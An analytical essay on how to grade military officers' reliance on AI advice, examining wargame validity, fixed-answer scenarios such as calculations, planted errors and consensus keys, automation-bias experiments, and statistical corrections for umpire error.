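Suppose an AI system recommends firing the missiles at the Chinese fleet, and an officer who would rather bomb captured ports follows the advice. The advice is sensible in the base case and useless in the pessimistic ones. If the briefing states what the missile can do, the decision is a fair test of whether she notices that the AI system has the wrong information. Otherwise, her score depends on a fact she had no way of knowing.

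It is unclear how much this assumption affected the outcome. In three runs that changed only this assumption, China suffered one clear defeat and two stalemates leaning against it, compared with two defeats and one such stalemate in the base case. This difference of one game in three could easily be chance. Cancian and colleagues consider the missile critical, but they base that judgement largely on how the campaigns unfolded.

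Assumptions can also be hard to tell apart from rules. The base case gives each defensive missile a 70 percent chance of stopping an incoming one. Ships fire two at a time, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.3², or 91 percent. After several such attempts and an allowance for breakdowns, 5.6 percent of slower missiles and 7.4 percent of supersonic ones get through. In real attacks since 1967 on ships that were alert and defended themselves, 34 of 124 missiles hit, or 27 percent. One alternative case therefore assumes that 25 percent get through. If China fires 40 of the slower missiles at an American squadron, about 2 hit in the base case and 10 in the alternative. Whether advice to hold position looks brave or reckless might therefore depend on which case the game uses.

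CSIS has since used a range of scenarios in the same way to study a blockade of Taiwan in *Lights Out?*, which draws on 26 games.

### A game played just before the war

Game results can also be checked against a real war. In the two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Marine Corps University in the United States ran a four-day game about the start of such an invasion. *The Wargame Before the War* (Lacey, Barrick and Barrick, 2022) compares the game with the first five days of fighting. One of its authors had run the game, and the other two had played the opposing sides.

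| Event | In the game | In the war, by the fifth day |
|---|---|---|
| Advance from Crimea | The fastest Russian advance | Russian forces in nearly the same positions |
| Armoured advance near Kharkiv | Passed north of the city towards the Dnieper | Appeared to follow the same route |
| Strikes in the first 24 hours | All aimed at Ukraine's air force and air defences | About the same number, spread over more kinds of target |
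| Ukraine's air force | Almost wiped out by day three | Reportedly flying more than 30 sorties a day |
| Start of the main ground attack | After a period of air and missile strikes | At the same time as the strikes |
| Ukrainian forces at Kharkiv | Three brigades left the city to counterattack | Stayed in the city, which held |

The game was best at predicting where the Russians would go. That is impressive, although the map and the armies' known starting positions helped the players a lot. It was much worse at predicting what the Russian strikes would achieve. Lacey and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of targets, because the real strikes were too scattered to cripple the air defences. If they are right, the umpire's ruling may have been sound, and the real Russian commanders made a different decision from the Russian player. Nobody can check the ruling, because Russia never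 tried the concentrated attack.

If an AI system had advised the Ukrainian commander to plan on having no air force after day three, that advice would have been right in the game but wrong in the actual war.

In the game, the Ukrainians left Kharkiv to counterattack, each side lost a brigade, and the players concluded afterwards that the Ukrainians should have stayed in the city. In the war they did stay, and the city held. These results cannot simply be compared to test the two options, because Russia controlled the sky in the game but not in the war. The city might have fallen in the game even if the brigades had stayed.

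Lacey and colleagues also use a generous standard of success. They say that nothing in the war had much surprised those involved, because almost all of it had happened in the game or come up in discussion. Players discuss many possibilities in four days, and a game credited with all of them can hardly fail. Tetlock's forecasting tournaments tried to avoid this problem by settling the questions in advance. In April 2022, Lacey's team described the game in the Modern War Institute's *Wargaming a Long War* as "remarkably prescient" about the first week. By then Russian forces had withdrawn from around Kyiv, which the game could not have predicted because it stopped after a few days.

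### Overrating the enemy

Researchers at RAND made a harder comparison, between the invasion of Ukraine and games they had run for eight years about a Russian attack on the Baltic states. Russian ground forces often succeeded in those games. In *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, 2023), the researchers report that the Russian army in Ukraine had worse equipment and training than they had expected. It also had supply problems from very early in the war, which made them question whether it could have sustained a rapid advance to the Baltic capitals.

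These findings do not refute the Baltic games. Russia expected Ukraine to collapse and prepared accordingly, whereas the games assumed that Russia would prepare more seriously for a war with NATO. Gentile and colleagues warn against assuming that Russia will underestimate its next opponent too.

American planners made a similar error before the 1991 Gulf War. According to Cancian and colleagues, results depended heavily on whether the planners thought eight years of war with Iran had hardened the Iraqi army or worn it out. The models were based on Iraq's apparent strength, and their forecasts of American casualties were several orders of magnitude too high.

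Overrating an enemy is a sensible precaution when a general is deciding how many troops to send. But when game results are used to score officers, overrating the enemy penalises those who accept bold advice, as the combat models that undervalued surprise did.

### Forecasts of disguised conflicts

The Ukraine and Baltic comparisons each involve one war and no control group. The best controlled evidence comes from a series of experiments by Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, on predicting the decisions people make in conflicts. Green disguised real disputes and asked participants to choose the actual decision from a list. Disguised history can also be used in exercises, but Green used it to compare forecasting methods.

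Some participants read the case and predicted the outcome using their own judgment. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, received the same material. Other participants took roles, met in groups and acted out the dispute, usually for up to an hour. Each group's decision counted as its forecast.

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) combined new results with earlier data from the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong. Across six conflicts, 290 unaided judges made 207 forecasts and got 28 percent right, about the same as chance. Twenty-one game theorists made 99 forecasts and got 37 percent right. Role-playing by 933 participants produced 158 forecasts, of which 64 percent were right.

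The game theorists were ahead of the unaided judges only because of one case, in which a drug company's board decided what to do about a harmful product and no opponent took part. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) dropped that case and added three new ones. The table shows four of its eight conflicts and the average for all eight.

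| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided students | Game theorists | Role-play by students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest over government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Iraq and Syria's dispute over river water, 1975 | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Average of all eight | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

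Critics suggested that Green had chosen conflicts unsuited to game theory. He chose the three new cases to match types of conflict that game theorists had tried to forecast, and role-playing still did better in each. He also found that role-playing's advantage was about as large in the conflicts game theorists found easy as in those they found hard. A commentary, *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, argues that the 2002 design was biased in favour of game theory.

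A more serious doubt is whether the game theorists used game theory. Only 21 of the 558 people Green first contacted took part, and they were unpaid. Students with some training in game theory rated the participants' explanations for signs of its use, and the average rating was 2.2 out of 10. Green may therefore have compared role-playing with the quick opinions of busy experts. But other experts did no better. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, reports that experts without a formal method got about a third of their forecasts right, while forecasters who systematically compared the case with similar past conflicts got 45 percent right.

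The advantage of role-playing seems real, though eight conflicts are a small sample. It supports having people play the enemy in a wargame instead of having the scenario's author guess what the enemy will do. It offers much less support for the umpire's rulings, because only one of the eight conflicts was between states close to war, and the question there was whether they would fight, not who would win.

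A single game would also be a risky answer key. If an instructor used one group's decision as the correct answer for how an opponent would act, that answer would be wrong 38 percent of the time on average. Combining the groups' forecasts gave the right answer in seven of the eight conflicts, all but the artists' protest. A staff course would therefore need to run the same situation many times before the training began, and even then the combined answer could be wrong.

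### Why one war cannot settle the matter

Comparing a wargame with one real war would not show whether the game was right, even if the record of the war were accurate. Caffrey (2013), in *Wargaming for Defense Practitioners*, training slides for the US Air Force, describes both a wargame and a war as one pass through a series of chance events. Either could have turned out differently, and the war that happens need not be the most likely one.

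A simple calculation shows how little one war can reveal. Suppose an invasion fails in 80 percent of the runs of one game and in 40 percent of the runs of another. An analyst considers the two games equally likely to be accurate. The real invasion then fails. The probability that the first game is the accurate one rises from 50 percent to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 67 percent

If the invasion had succeeded, the probability would have fallen to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 25 percent. Either outcome is weak evidence. Five separate invasions that all failed would raise the figure to 97 percent, but each war happens only once. One war could refute a game outright only if what happened was impossible in the game.

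The percentages in this example also assume that the runs represent the real chances. China's 2 wins in 24 CSIS runs do not mean that it has an 8 percent chance of taking Taiwan, because the researchers chose to play mostly pessimistic cases. They could have produced more Chinese victories by playing "Taiwan alone" ten times.

Caffrey lists four reasons why a game may differ from later events:

- The situation in the scenario never arises.
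- The real enemy acts differently from the players.
- The real friendly side acts differently from the players.
- The umpire's rulings are wrong.

Only the last is an error by the umpire, so a mismatch does not show that a ruling was wrong, and the Midway rehearsal illustrates that a match does not show it was right. Like Downes-Martin, Caffrey has more confidence in games about familiar tactical problems such as the river crossing, but he trusts even these games less after one run than after many.

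### "Insight, not prediction"

Many wargamers would reply that games are not meant to be judged by these comparisons. Cancian and colleagues state that their method "is not predictive" and that it provides plausible outcomes to inform judgement. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*, written by practitioners, uses a four-part working definition of a valid game: the sponsor's objectives suit a game and drive its design, play follows the design, the reporting is honest and complete, and the sponsor accepts the game as valid. The paper considers this definition insufficient, but the definition notably does not mention agreement with real events.

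Caffrey disagrees. "Every wargame predicts the future", he writes. He thinks most forecasts from games are close enough to be useful, while some are so wrong that they mislead. Lacey and colleagues come close to holding both views. They warn against using games to predict, but then suggest that the war would not have shocked anyone in the Pentagon or the White House who had played their game.

The "insight" reply is a good defence of games that prepare people for what might happen. Caffrey quotes Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, as saying that nothing in the war had surprised him except the kamikaze attacks. A game can prepare a commander in this way without showing how likely any of the events are.

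Scoring an officer's reliance on AI advice requires a game that can predict results, because marking her wrong for following the AI system means predicting that the option nobody played would have done better. Organisers who tell the sponsor that their game does not predict results therefore cannot use its results to mark her wrong.

Organisers could instead say that the score applies only inside the game. This position is consistent, and it is fair to the trainee if the briefing states the assumptions that matter. But the score then measures how well the trainee judges advice about an invented situation, and organisers would need separate evidence that the skill carries over to real operations.

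An instructor can grade more confidently when the AI's advice is bad under many different assumptions. In both the base and pessimistic runs of the CSIS game, China destroyed every American or Japanese surface ship that approached Taiwan. An officer who overrode a recommendation to send a destroyer there would deserve a good mark more than one who guessed correctly about the JASSM-ER. But all 24 runs used the same rules, so their results could agree even if the rules were wrong.

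## Scenarios with an answer fixed in advance

An instructor can do without umpires and combat models by setting problems whose answers are fixed before anyone plays. The answer can come from a calculation, an error planted in the AI system's output, a disguised historical case or agreement among experts. Officers who make the same choice get the same mark, and there is no umpire to sway. Officers can still dispute the answer key, and some keys are much easier to defend than others.

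### Calculated answers

A lot of staff work is arithmetic. Suppose the brigade must have all 200 of its vehicles at a crossing site by 05:15. It sets off at 02:00 and drives at 16 kilometres an hour, with one vehicle every 50 metres. The northern site is 48 kilometres away and the southern one 40. The AI system recommends the northern site and gives the brigade's arrival time as 05:00.

That is when the first vehicle arrives. The column is 10 kilometres long, so the last vehicle arrives 10/16 of an hour, or about 38 minutes, later.

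| | Northern site | Southern site |
|---|---|---|
| First vehicle arrives | 05:00 | 04:30 |
| Last vehicle arrives | 05:38 | 05:08 |
| Deadline of 05:15 | Missed | Met |

This answer passes the attribution test because the author can calculate the results of both options. It is also clear and repeatable, and it is independent as long as the author does not use the adviser's own software to produce it.

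An officer who followed the advice could still dispute the assumptions. The brigade would meet the deadline at both sites at 18 kilometres an hour and at neither at 15, and the answer key is right only for speeds between about 15.4 and 17.8. The author can state the speed in the briefing or choose distances that give the same answer at any plausible speed. The officer might also argue that the northern site is worth a delay of 23 minutes. The calculation shows only which site meets the deadline, so the briefing has to say that the deadline is binding.

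When the answer is a number, advice can be wrong and still worth following. Suppose a move needs 40,000 litres of fuel, the officer estimates 25,000 and the AI system estimates 34,000. Adopting the system's figure brings her closer to the right answer, but the two-by-two table would record over-reliance. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, faced this problem when they asked people to estimate the number of beans in a jar. They counted advice as good if it was closer than the participant's own first estimate. That rule would suit many staff estimates, but a brigade with 34,000 litres would still run out of fuel, so a scenario's author might prefer to mark any figure below 40,000 as wrong.

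### Errors planted in the AI's output

The author can also insert a mistake into sound AI output. For example, the briefing gives a bridge's load limit as 40 tonnes, but the author changes the AI system's plan to say 70 tonnes and send 60-tonne tanks across. An officer who approves the plan has missed an error that she could have found by reading the briefing, and she would have little basis for disputing the error because the briefing states the limit.

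A scenario's author can easily show that a planted factual error is wrong by pointing to the briefing, map or manual it contradicts. Showing that one plan is better than another is much harder, because the author would need to know how both would have turned out against an enemy who reacts to them.

Instructors can easily confuse the two when they score. If the planted error is the width of a side road that the plan never uses, an officer might spot and correct the error and still sensibly follow the plan. An instructor who labels the whole plan "wrong advice" would then mark her down for over-reliance. It is safer to score how she handles the false statement, and to score her decision on the plan only when the error makes the plan unworkable, as it does with the tanks.

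Officers might also object that no real system would make such a mistake. Scenario writers can answer this by copying errors that AI systems have made. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* by Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) describes an oral examination in which ChatGPT presented an outdated procurement process as current and invented a reference to the college's curriculum. The wrong advice should be as fluent as the right advice, which Bo and colleagues achieved by having GPT-4o write both. Scenario writers also have to check the output they believe is sound, because a mistake they miss there would make the answer key wrong.

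Planting many errors also changes how many errors trainees expect. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people over-relied more on consistently accurate automation than on automation whose accuracy varied.

### Disguised history

An exercise author can disguise a real battle in the same way that Green disguised his conflicts. In the first days of the 2022 invasion, the Ukrainian forces at Kharkiv stayed in the city, and it held. The author could rename the city, rotate the map and ask whether the defenders should stay or counterattack at once. If the AI system recommends an immediate counterattack, that advice is wrong according to the historical answer key.

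But history records the result of only one option. The main Ukrainian counterattacks around Kharkiv came weeks later, so nobody knows whether an immediate one would have lost the city or broken the Russian advance. Luck may also have affected the actual result. A historical result is strong evidence about the option the commander chose because it happened to real troops, but like a single run of a wargame, it fails the attribution test.

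Historians can dispute the record too, as they do with the Midway rehearsal. Officers study military history, so some will recognise the battle and answer from memory. The AI adviser may do the same, because language models are trained on accounts of famous battles. Its advice would then look better than it would in a new war. Changing more details makes the case harder to recognise, but it also weakens the claim that the real result still applies.

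A scenario author can avoid the missing branch by asking for a prediction instead of a plan. The question "Will the enemy reach the river by the third evening?" has one recorded answer, which shows whether "yes" or "no" was right. Green's participants had this kind of task, since they predicted what the parties decided rather than what the parties should have decided. An instructor could likewise ask officers to accept or reject an AI system's predictions. A sensible prediction can still turn out wrong, so the instructor would need many such cases.

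### The school solution

Military colleges have traditionally marked tactical problems against a "school solution", a model plan that instructors write by applying doctrine to the problem. This standard is clear and repeatable, but its validity depends on whether the doctrine suits the situation. If the school solution is a daylight crossing and the AI system recommends a night one, an officer who follows the advice loses marks whether or not the night crossing would have worked.

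Critics complain that school solutions teach students to guess what their instructors want. George Marshall, later the US Army's chief of staff in the Second World War, shared this concern when he ran instruction at the Infantry School around 1930. He wanted the class to see any student's answer that differed radically from the approved one but showed independent thought. The *Marine Corps Gazette* has published short tactical problems without an official answer. Readers send in solutions, and the magazine prints the best ones the following month.

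*The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) describes a compromise devised by Neil Hintze, a New York fire officer. Trainees read a scenario, rank several options at each decision point and write down their reasons. They then see how a panel of experts ranked the same options, and why. If the experts could not resolve a disagreement, the trainees also see the minority view, so they do not assume there is only one correct answer.

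Klein and Borders tested the method on 59 Marines. Three hours of training improved the match with the experts' rankings by 28 percent compared with a control group. In a second test, with 30 soldiers, one hour improved it by 21 percent. These results suggest that people can quickly learn to judge a situation more like the expert panel, but they aren't evidence that the panel is right. An instructor who adapted the method for AI advice could exclude from scoring any decision on which the experts were split.

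### Scoring by consensus

Legree, Psotka and colleagues (2005) at the US Army Research Institute asked whether an answer key needs experts. *Using Consensus Based Measurement to Assess Emotional Intelligence* describes a method that builds the key from test-takers' answers. It uses situational judgement tests, which present a short problem and several possible responses. Test-takers rate each response, and the average ratings become the key. A person's score depends on how close their ratings are to the averages.

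At the river, the ratings might look like this, on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good):

| Possible action | Average rating | Officer's rating | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send scouts across first | 7.9 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Cross at dawn | 6.8 | 8 | 1.2 |
| Wait until dark | 5.1 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Cross at once without scouting | 1.4 | 1 | 0.4 |

The officer's average distance is 1.15, and a smaller distance is better. To score reliance, the instructor could count the AI system's advice to cross at dawn as right because the group rated crossing at dawn above waiting until dark.

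The method assumes that inexperienced people's mistakes differ and largely cancel out, while the things they agree on tend to be correct. Legree and colleagues tested this by comparing keys from examinees with keys from experts. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship between the two keys, or between the scores based on them.

| Test | Experts | Examinees | Correlation between keys | Correlation between scores |
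|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | A small group | 193 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Skills of non-commissioned officers | 88 | 1,891 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Military leadership | 50 lieutenant colonels | 355 West Point cadets | 0.96 | Above 0.995 |

The cadets and the lieutenant colonels produced almost the same key, although the cadets had no years of service and the lieutenant colonels averaged 18. Scores on the test still differed between the groups, because individual cadets' answers were further from the key. Even the top quarter of cadets scored lower on average than the lieutenant colonels.

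This makes consensus scoring attractive when experts are scarce. Brown, Grossenbacher and colleagues add in *Can you crowdsource expertise?* (2021) that test developers often define "expert" vaguely and inconsistently. For three tests, the researchers compared scoring keys from experts with keys from online crowds, and the two tended to agree.

But two keys can correlate highly and still differ on close decisions. The leadership and supervision tests include many responses, some plainly better than others. If two groups agree on nearly all of them, a disagreement about whether to cross at dawn or after dark hardly changes the correlation. These tests also deal mostly with managing people, which cadets may know more about than bridging a river under fire.

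The larger risk is a mistake that all the raters share. Legree and colleagues state that their reasoning depends on there being no systematic biases, and they acknowledge that a consensus can be wrong. Officers who have all trained on combat models that understate the effect of surprise may all underrate a surprise attack. If they all consult the same AI system before rating the options, the key may reproduce its advice. The raters should therefore neither use the system nor see its recommendation.

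Agreement with experts cannot rule out shared mistakes, so it is better to check against real events. Legree and colleagues did this with a driving test in which soldiers rated how much a driver should slow down in 14 conditions, such as snow, worn tyres or an argument at home. Soldiers whose ratings were closer to the consensus tended to have caused fewer crashes, but the correlations were weak, at most 0.20 in size. A consensus key for tactical decisions would need similar evidence, which is much harder to collect.

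The table compares the four sources of a fixed answer on the five tests.

| Source | Clarity | Repeatability | Independence | Validity | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the adviser's software did not produce the key | Yes, if the assumptions hold | Yes, if the author calculates both options |
| Planted error | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes for the false statement | Yes for the statement, but for the plan only if the error is fatal |
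| Historical result | Yes | Yes | Doubtful if the officer or adviser recognises the case | Strong for the option taken | No |
| Expert agreement | Yes | Only if another panel would agree | Yes, if the experts do not see the advice | Uncertain without outside evidence | Only as good as the experts' judgement of both options |

### An examination without an answer key

Some colleges grade difficult problems without a fixed answer. In February and March 2026, the Army War College did this with AI systems in MilBench, a pilot run by Boyce and colleagues. Eight faculty members in three panels gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok the oral examination that senior officers take at the college. The systems answered two or three broad questions, such as how the United States should confront the main threat in a region, and then unscripted follow-ups.

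The examiners graded each system on its integration of course concepts, strategic thinking and communication. The grading guide describes levels of quality, not correct answers. For example, an "outstanding" candidate shows "exceptional thinking skills", and a "superior" one shows "above average" skills. All four systems passed. Claude averaged 3.98 out of a possible 4.33, and the others averaged between 3.28 and 3.38.

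Claude led consistently across the panels, but the grades varied more. One panel gave Gemini an A-minus, another a B-plus and the third something lower. One examiner gave Claude the highest grade in every category for its thoroughness, while another preferred candidates who state an opinion and defend it. A third gave grades averaging in the A range, then predicted below-average to failing grades in a survey afterwards. Boyce and colleagues recommend calibrating the graders and note that the examiners knew they were grading AI systems, which may have affected the results.

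This suggests that an instructor scoring reliance should ask a panel which of two recommendations is better instead of asking it to grade each one. In MilBench, communication counted for a third of the grade. If an instructor used such grades to decide whether advice was right, officers would earn marks for following well-expressed advice.

### Experiments with known answers

Aircraft identification is a military task with an indisputable answer. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used this task before the West Point study did, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten scored rounds in which any advice was right or wrong at random.

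People who got every practice picture right switched their answer after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right. The estimated switching rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. Most of the results, however, combine switches to right advice with switches to wrong advice, so they do not measure appropriate reliance.

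Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, hardly better than guessing, although they had no time limit and could see every feature. Trainees can struggle to find an answer even when the problem's author is certain of it. If an instructor set problems like these, many reliance errors would come from trainees not knowing the task. A trial run before the course would show which problems are too hard.

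The newer West Point study shows that knowing the correct answer in advance does not guarantee a sound score. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets failed to follow correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials. But they define following advice as switching to it, so a cadet who was right from the start, and then saw the AI system agree, appears to count as having rejected correct advice. The number of trials supports this reading. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and AI advice appeared in about four rounds out of nine, which gives roughly 524 trials. Kahn and colleagues analysed 516, so they cannot have left out the many cases of initial agreement, which the Schemmer approach would have dropped.

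*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), a study at Delft University of Technology, came closer to scored feedback. In it, 249 people answered six multiple-choice logic questions with AI advice, then four more, then another six. The advice was right on four questions in each set of six and on two of the middle four. For half the participants, the middle questions were a tutorial that revealed the correct answers and explained why any wrong choice was wrong. These participants could see both their own mistakes and the AI system's.

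He and colleagues also asked participants how many in each set of six they thought they had got right. The table shows how participants who misjudged their first score performed before and after the tutorial.

| Measure | Underrated themselves (37 people) | Overrated themselves (50 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 73% before, 55% after | 46% before, 51% after |
| Relative AI reliance | 68% before, 45% after | 24% before, 36% after |
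| Relative self-reliance | 72% before, 30% after | 29% before, 52% after |

The tutorial seems to have helped people who overrated themselves and hurt those who underrated themselves, although the improvements were not statistically significant by the study's threshold. He and colleagues suggest that those who underrated themselves may have become overconfident, or lost trust in the AI system after seeing it fail.

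Chance could explain much of the pattern too. People who were lucky on the first six questions were more likely to have underrated their score, and unlucky people were more likely to have overrated it. Lucky people tend to do worse the next time and unlucky people better, with or without a tutorial, and both groups moved towards the overall average of 57 percent. For these groups, He and colleagues compared results only with the same group's earlier ones, not with those of similar people who had no tutorial. When they compared all the participants who had the tutorial with all those who did not, they found no significant effect on accuracy or reliance. Each set of questions contained only two pieces of wrong advice, so a person's self-reliance rate depended on two answers at most.

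The study is still a useful warning that feedback highlighting the AI system's errors could teach some officers to distrust it too much. Instructors should therefore also show them the cases in which following its advice would have helped.

Bo and colleagues found a similar trade-off with 400 people, who answered questions from the US law school admission test and estimated numbers of beans. They tried a warning to verify the advice, highlighting uncertain words, and leaving the final answer out of the advice. These measures reduced over-reliance, but mostly by making people rely less on all advice, good or bad. Only the warning improved appropriate reliance, and only on the law school questions. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one. Officers may therefore need an external answer key to discover their mistakes, since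 their own confidence is a poor guide.

### Whether these are the right problems

The main objection to fixed answers is that problems with clear answers may not be the ones in which commanders need judgement. Software can check a march table, but no calculation can settle whether a commander should risk a battalion to save a day. Boyce and colleagues similarly argue that military colleges should concentrate on the ability to weigh values that have no common measure, because AI systems can already supply much of the knowledge that examinations test.

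The objection holds for a choice between two workable plans, but questions with factual answers can matter a great deal in war. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian, but the crew rejected that output. In 2003 failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn also blame an organisational habit of defaulting to the automated settings. In both cases, somebody could have established whose aircraft it was. Open-ended plans also depend on facts that an officer can check, such as load limits and arrival times.

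A second reply is that the habit of checking might carry over. An officer who has learned to compare an AI system's figures with the briefing may also question its assumptions about the enemy. There is some evidence that training carries over between similar problems. In Hintze's original study, fire officers worked through four scenarios. On the last one, the 14 who had received the experts' feedback scored 86.9 for agreement with the experts, compared with 73.6 for the 15 who hadn't. But all four scenarios were from the same profession and used the same kind of question. In the Delft study, the tutorial had no clear overall benefit even on further questions of the same type.

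West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did, even after adjustment for practice scores and knowledge of AI. Kahn and colleagues think military education may be the reason, but they did not test this.

None of these experiments trained people on problems with fixed answers and then tested them on open ones. A staff college could do so by giving half of its officers practice with planted errors, then giving everyone an open planning problem with AI advice. The instructors would record which officers checked the figures and assumptions behind the recommendation, which doesn't require knowing the best plan. They should include some plans whose figures are all correct but which a panel of experts has rejected, because officers who have practised only on false figures may stop checking once they find that the figures are correct.

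## How wrong rulings distort a reliance score

Only some staff work has fixed answers. To score open planning problems, an instructor has to accept someone's ruling on whether the AI system's advice was right, and some of those rulings will be wrong. Each wrong ruling makes the mark for one decision wrong. Together, wrong rulings also distort the officer's overall rates, and they distort her rate of overriding bad advice far more than her rate of following good advice.

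### One hundred decisions

Suppose an officer receives 100 pieces of advice over a long course, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong. She follows 63 of the right ones and overrides 18 of the wrong ones. Her true rates are therefore 90 percent for following right advice and 60 percent for overriding wrong advice.

The umpire gets a random 8 percent of his rulings wrong, regardless of what the advice was or what she did with it. The table shows where her decisions end up on average.

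| What happened | Number | Umpire marks the advice right | Umpire marks the advice wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice, followed | 63 | 58.0 | 5.0 |
| Right advice, overridden | 7 | 6.4 | 0.6 |
| Wrong advice, followed | 12 | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| Wrong advice, overridden | 18 | 1.4 | 16.6 |
| Total | 100 | 66.8 | 33.2 |

The instructor knows what she did and how the umpire ruled, but not whether the ruling was correct. He therefore calculates:

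- Following right advice: (58.0 + 1.0) / 66.8 ≈ 88 percent
- Overriding wrong advice: (0.6 + 16.6) / 33.2 ≈ 52 percent

If 15 percent of rulings are wrong, the same calculation gives 55.35 / 64 ≈ 86 percent and 16.35 / 36 ≈ 45 percent. Her first rate falls by 4 points and her second by 15.

Wrong rulings distort the second rate more because wrong advice is rarer. With 8 percent errors, the umpire labels 5.6 pieces of right advice as wrong, and these make up 17 percent of all the advice labeled wrong. The officer overrode only a tenth of the right advice she received, so these cases pull her rate down. The umpire also labels 2.4 pieces of wrong advice as right, but these make up only 4 percent of a much larger group.

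A better AI system makes the problem worse. If the system is right 90 times in 100 and nothing else changes, the umpire marks 16.4 pieces of advice as wrong, although 7.2 of them were right. The officer's measured rate for overriding wrong advice falls to 38 percent, even though she is as good at it as before. This is a known effect in classifier evaluation. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* shows that when the reference answers contain errors, rates that should not depend on how common a condition is vary with it.

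Random errors also lower the scores of officers who use their judgement, but not the scores of those who follow every recommendation without reading it. With this umpire, an officer who makes the right choice every time would score 96 and 83 percent instead of 100 on both. One who follows every recommendation would still score 100 and zero, the same as with correct rulings.

Wrong rulings distort individual feedback even more. Our officer receives about 16 notices that she relied too much on the AI system, and 5 of them are false because she had correctly followed good advice. At a 15 percent error rate, almost half of these notices are false. If she takes them seriously, she will start overriding advice she should follow.

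### Estimating the error rate from disagreement

The instructor has no answer key for open problems, so he cannot count the umpire's mistakes. He can ask for a second ruling on each case and count how often the two differ. If each ruling is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the other, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

*d* = 2*e*(1 − *e*),  so  *e* = (1 − √(1 − 2*d*)) / 2

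Disagreement on 15 percent of cases therefore implies an error rate of about 8 percent. The repeat rates Epstein measured would imply error rates of roughly 1.5 to 3 percent for AI umpires that adjusted a rulebook's odds and 8 to 9 percent for those that ruled freely.

These are minimum figures, because the formula detects an error only when one ruling is wrong and the other is right. If both rulings are always wrong on the same 5 percent of cases, they agree on those cases, and 15 percent disagreement across the whole set would correspond to a true error rate of about 13 percent.

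The formula also assumes that every case is equally hard. If the umpire is always right on 70 percent of cases and guesses on the other 30 percent, two rulings on each case will disagree in half of the guessed cases, or 15 percent of all cases. Each ruling is also wrong in half of the guessed cases, so the true error rate is 15 percent, nearly twice the formula's estimate.

*Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) shows how an instructor can use three separate rulings on each case to estimate two error rates, one for right advice and one for wrong advice. In the example, a single umpire marks the advice right in 66.8 percent of cases, two umpires both do so in 59.4 percent, and all three do so in 54.5 percent. If the instructor knows that the system is right more than half the time, the only solution is that 70 percent of the advice is right and both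 error rates are 8 percent. Rulings from a fourth or fifth umpire on each case would only make these estimates more precise.

The method still requires the umpires to err independently. If all three share a false belief about river currents, the equations count it as part of the truth.

### Correcting the total

Once the instructor knows the two error rates, he can remove their average effect. Liu, Wang and Chen, in *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2022), give a formula for scoring people against a reference that is sometimes wrong. Let *e*₁ be the chance that the umpire marks right advice wrong, and *e*₀ the chance that he marks wrong advice right. *S*(*a*, 1) is the score the officer's action *a* would earn if the advice were truly right, and *S*(*a*, 0) the score if it were truly wrong. The surrogate score φ is then:

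- If the umpire marks the advice right: φ = [(1 − *e*₀) *S*(*a*, 1) − *e*₁ *S*(*a*, 0)] / (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁)
- If the umpire marks the advice wrong: φ = [(1 − *e*₁) *S*(*a*, 0) − *e*₀ *S*(*a*, 1)] / (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁)

Suppose a right choice earns 1 point, a wrong choice earns nothing, and both of the umpire's error rates are 8 percent. An officer who follows the advice gets 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.095 points, if the umpire rules her choice right. She loses 0.08 / 0.84, or about 0.095 points, if the umpire rules it wrong.

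To check the formula, take a case in which the advice was right and she followed it. The umpire marks it right 92 percent of the time and wrong 8 percent of the time, so her average score is

(0.92 × 0.92 − 0.08 × 0.08) / 0.84 = 0.84 / 0.84 = 1

That is the point she earned. If she had followed wrong advice, the two terms would cancel and her average would be zero. Over all 100 decisions, the umpire's rulings give her about 76 right choices, while the surrogate score gives the true figure of 81.

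Liu and colleagues designed the rule for people who state probabilities, but the algebra works for any score. Replication Markets, a project in which people forecast whether published studies would hold up when repeated, used it for questions that nobody would ever settle. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes finding a reference with known error rates as the remaining challenge. For the two separate rates, Sherwin (2022) derives similar formulas for medical tests in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*. These formulas recover the true 70 and 30 from the umpire's 66.8 and 33.2.

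The correction has a price. It is right on average, but it makes each individual score noisier. When both error rates equal *e*, the variance that the rulings add to each decision is

*e*(1 − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)²

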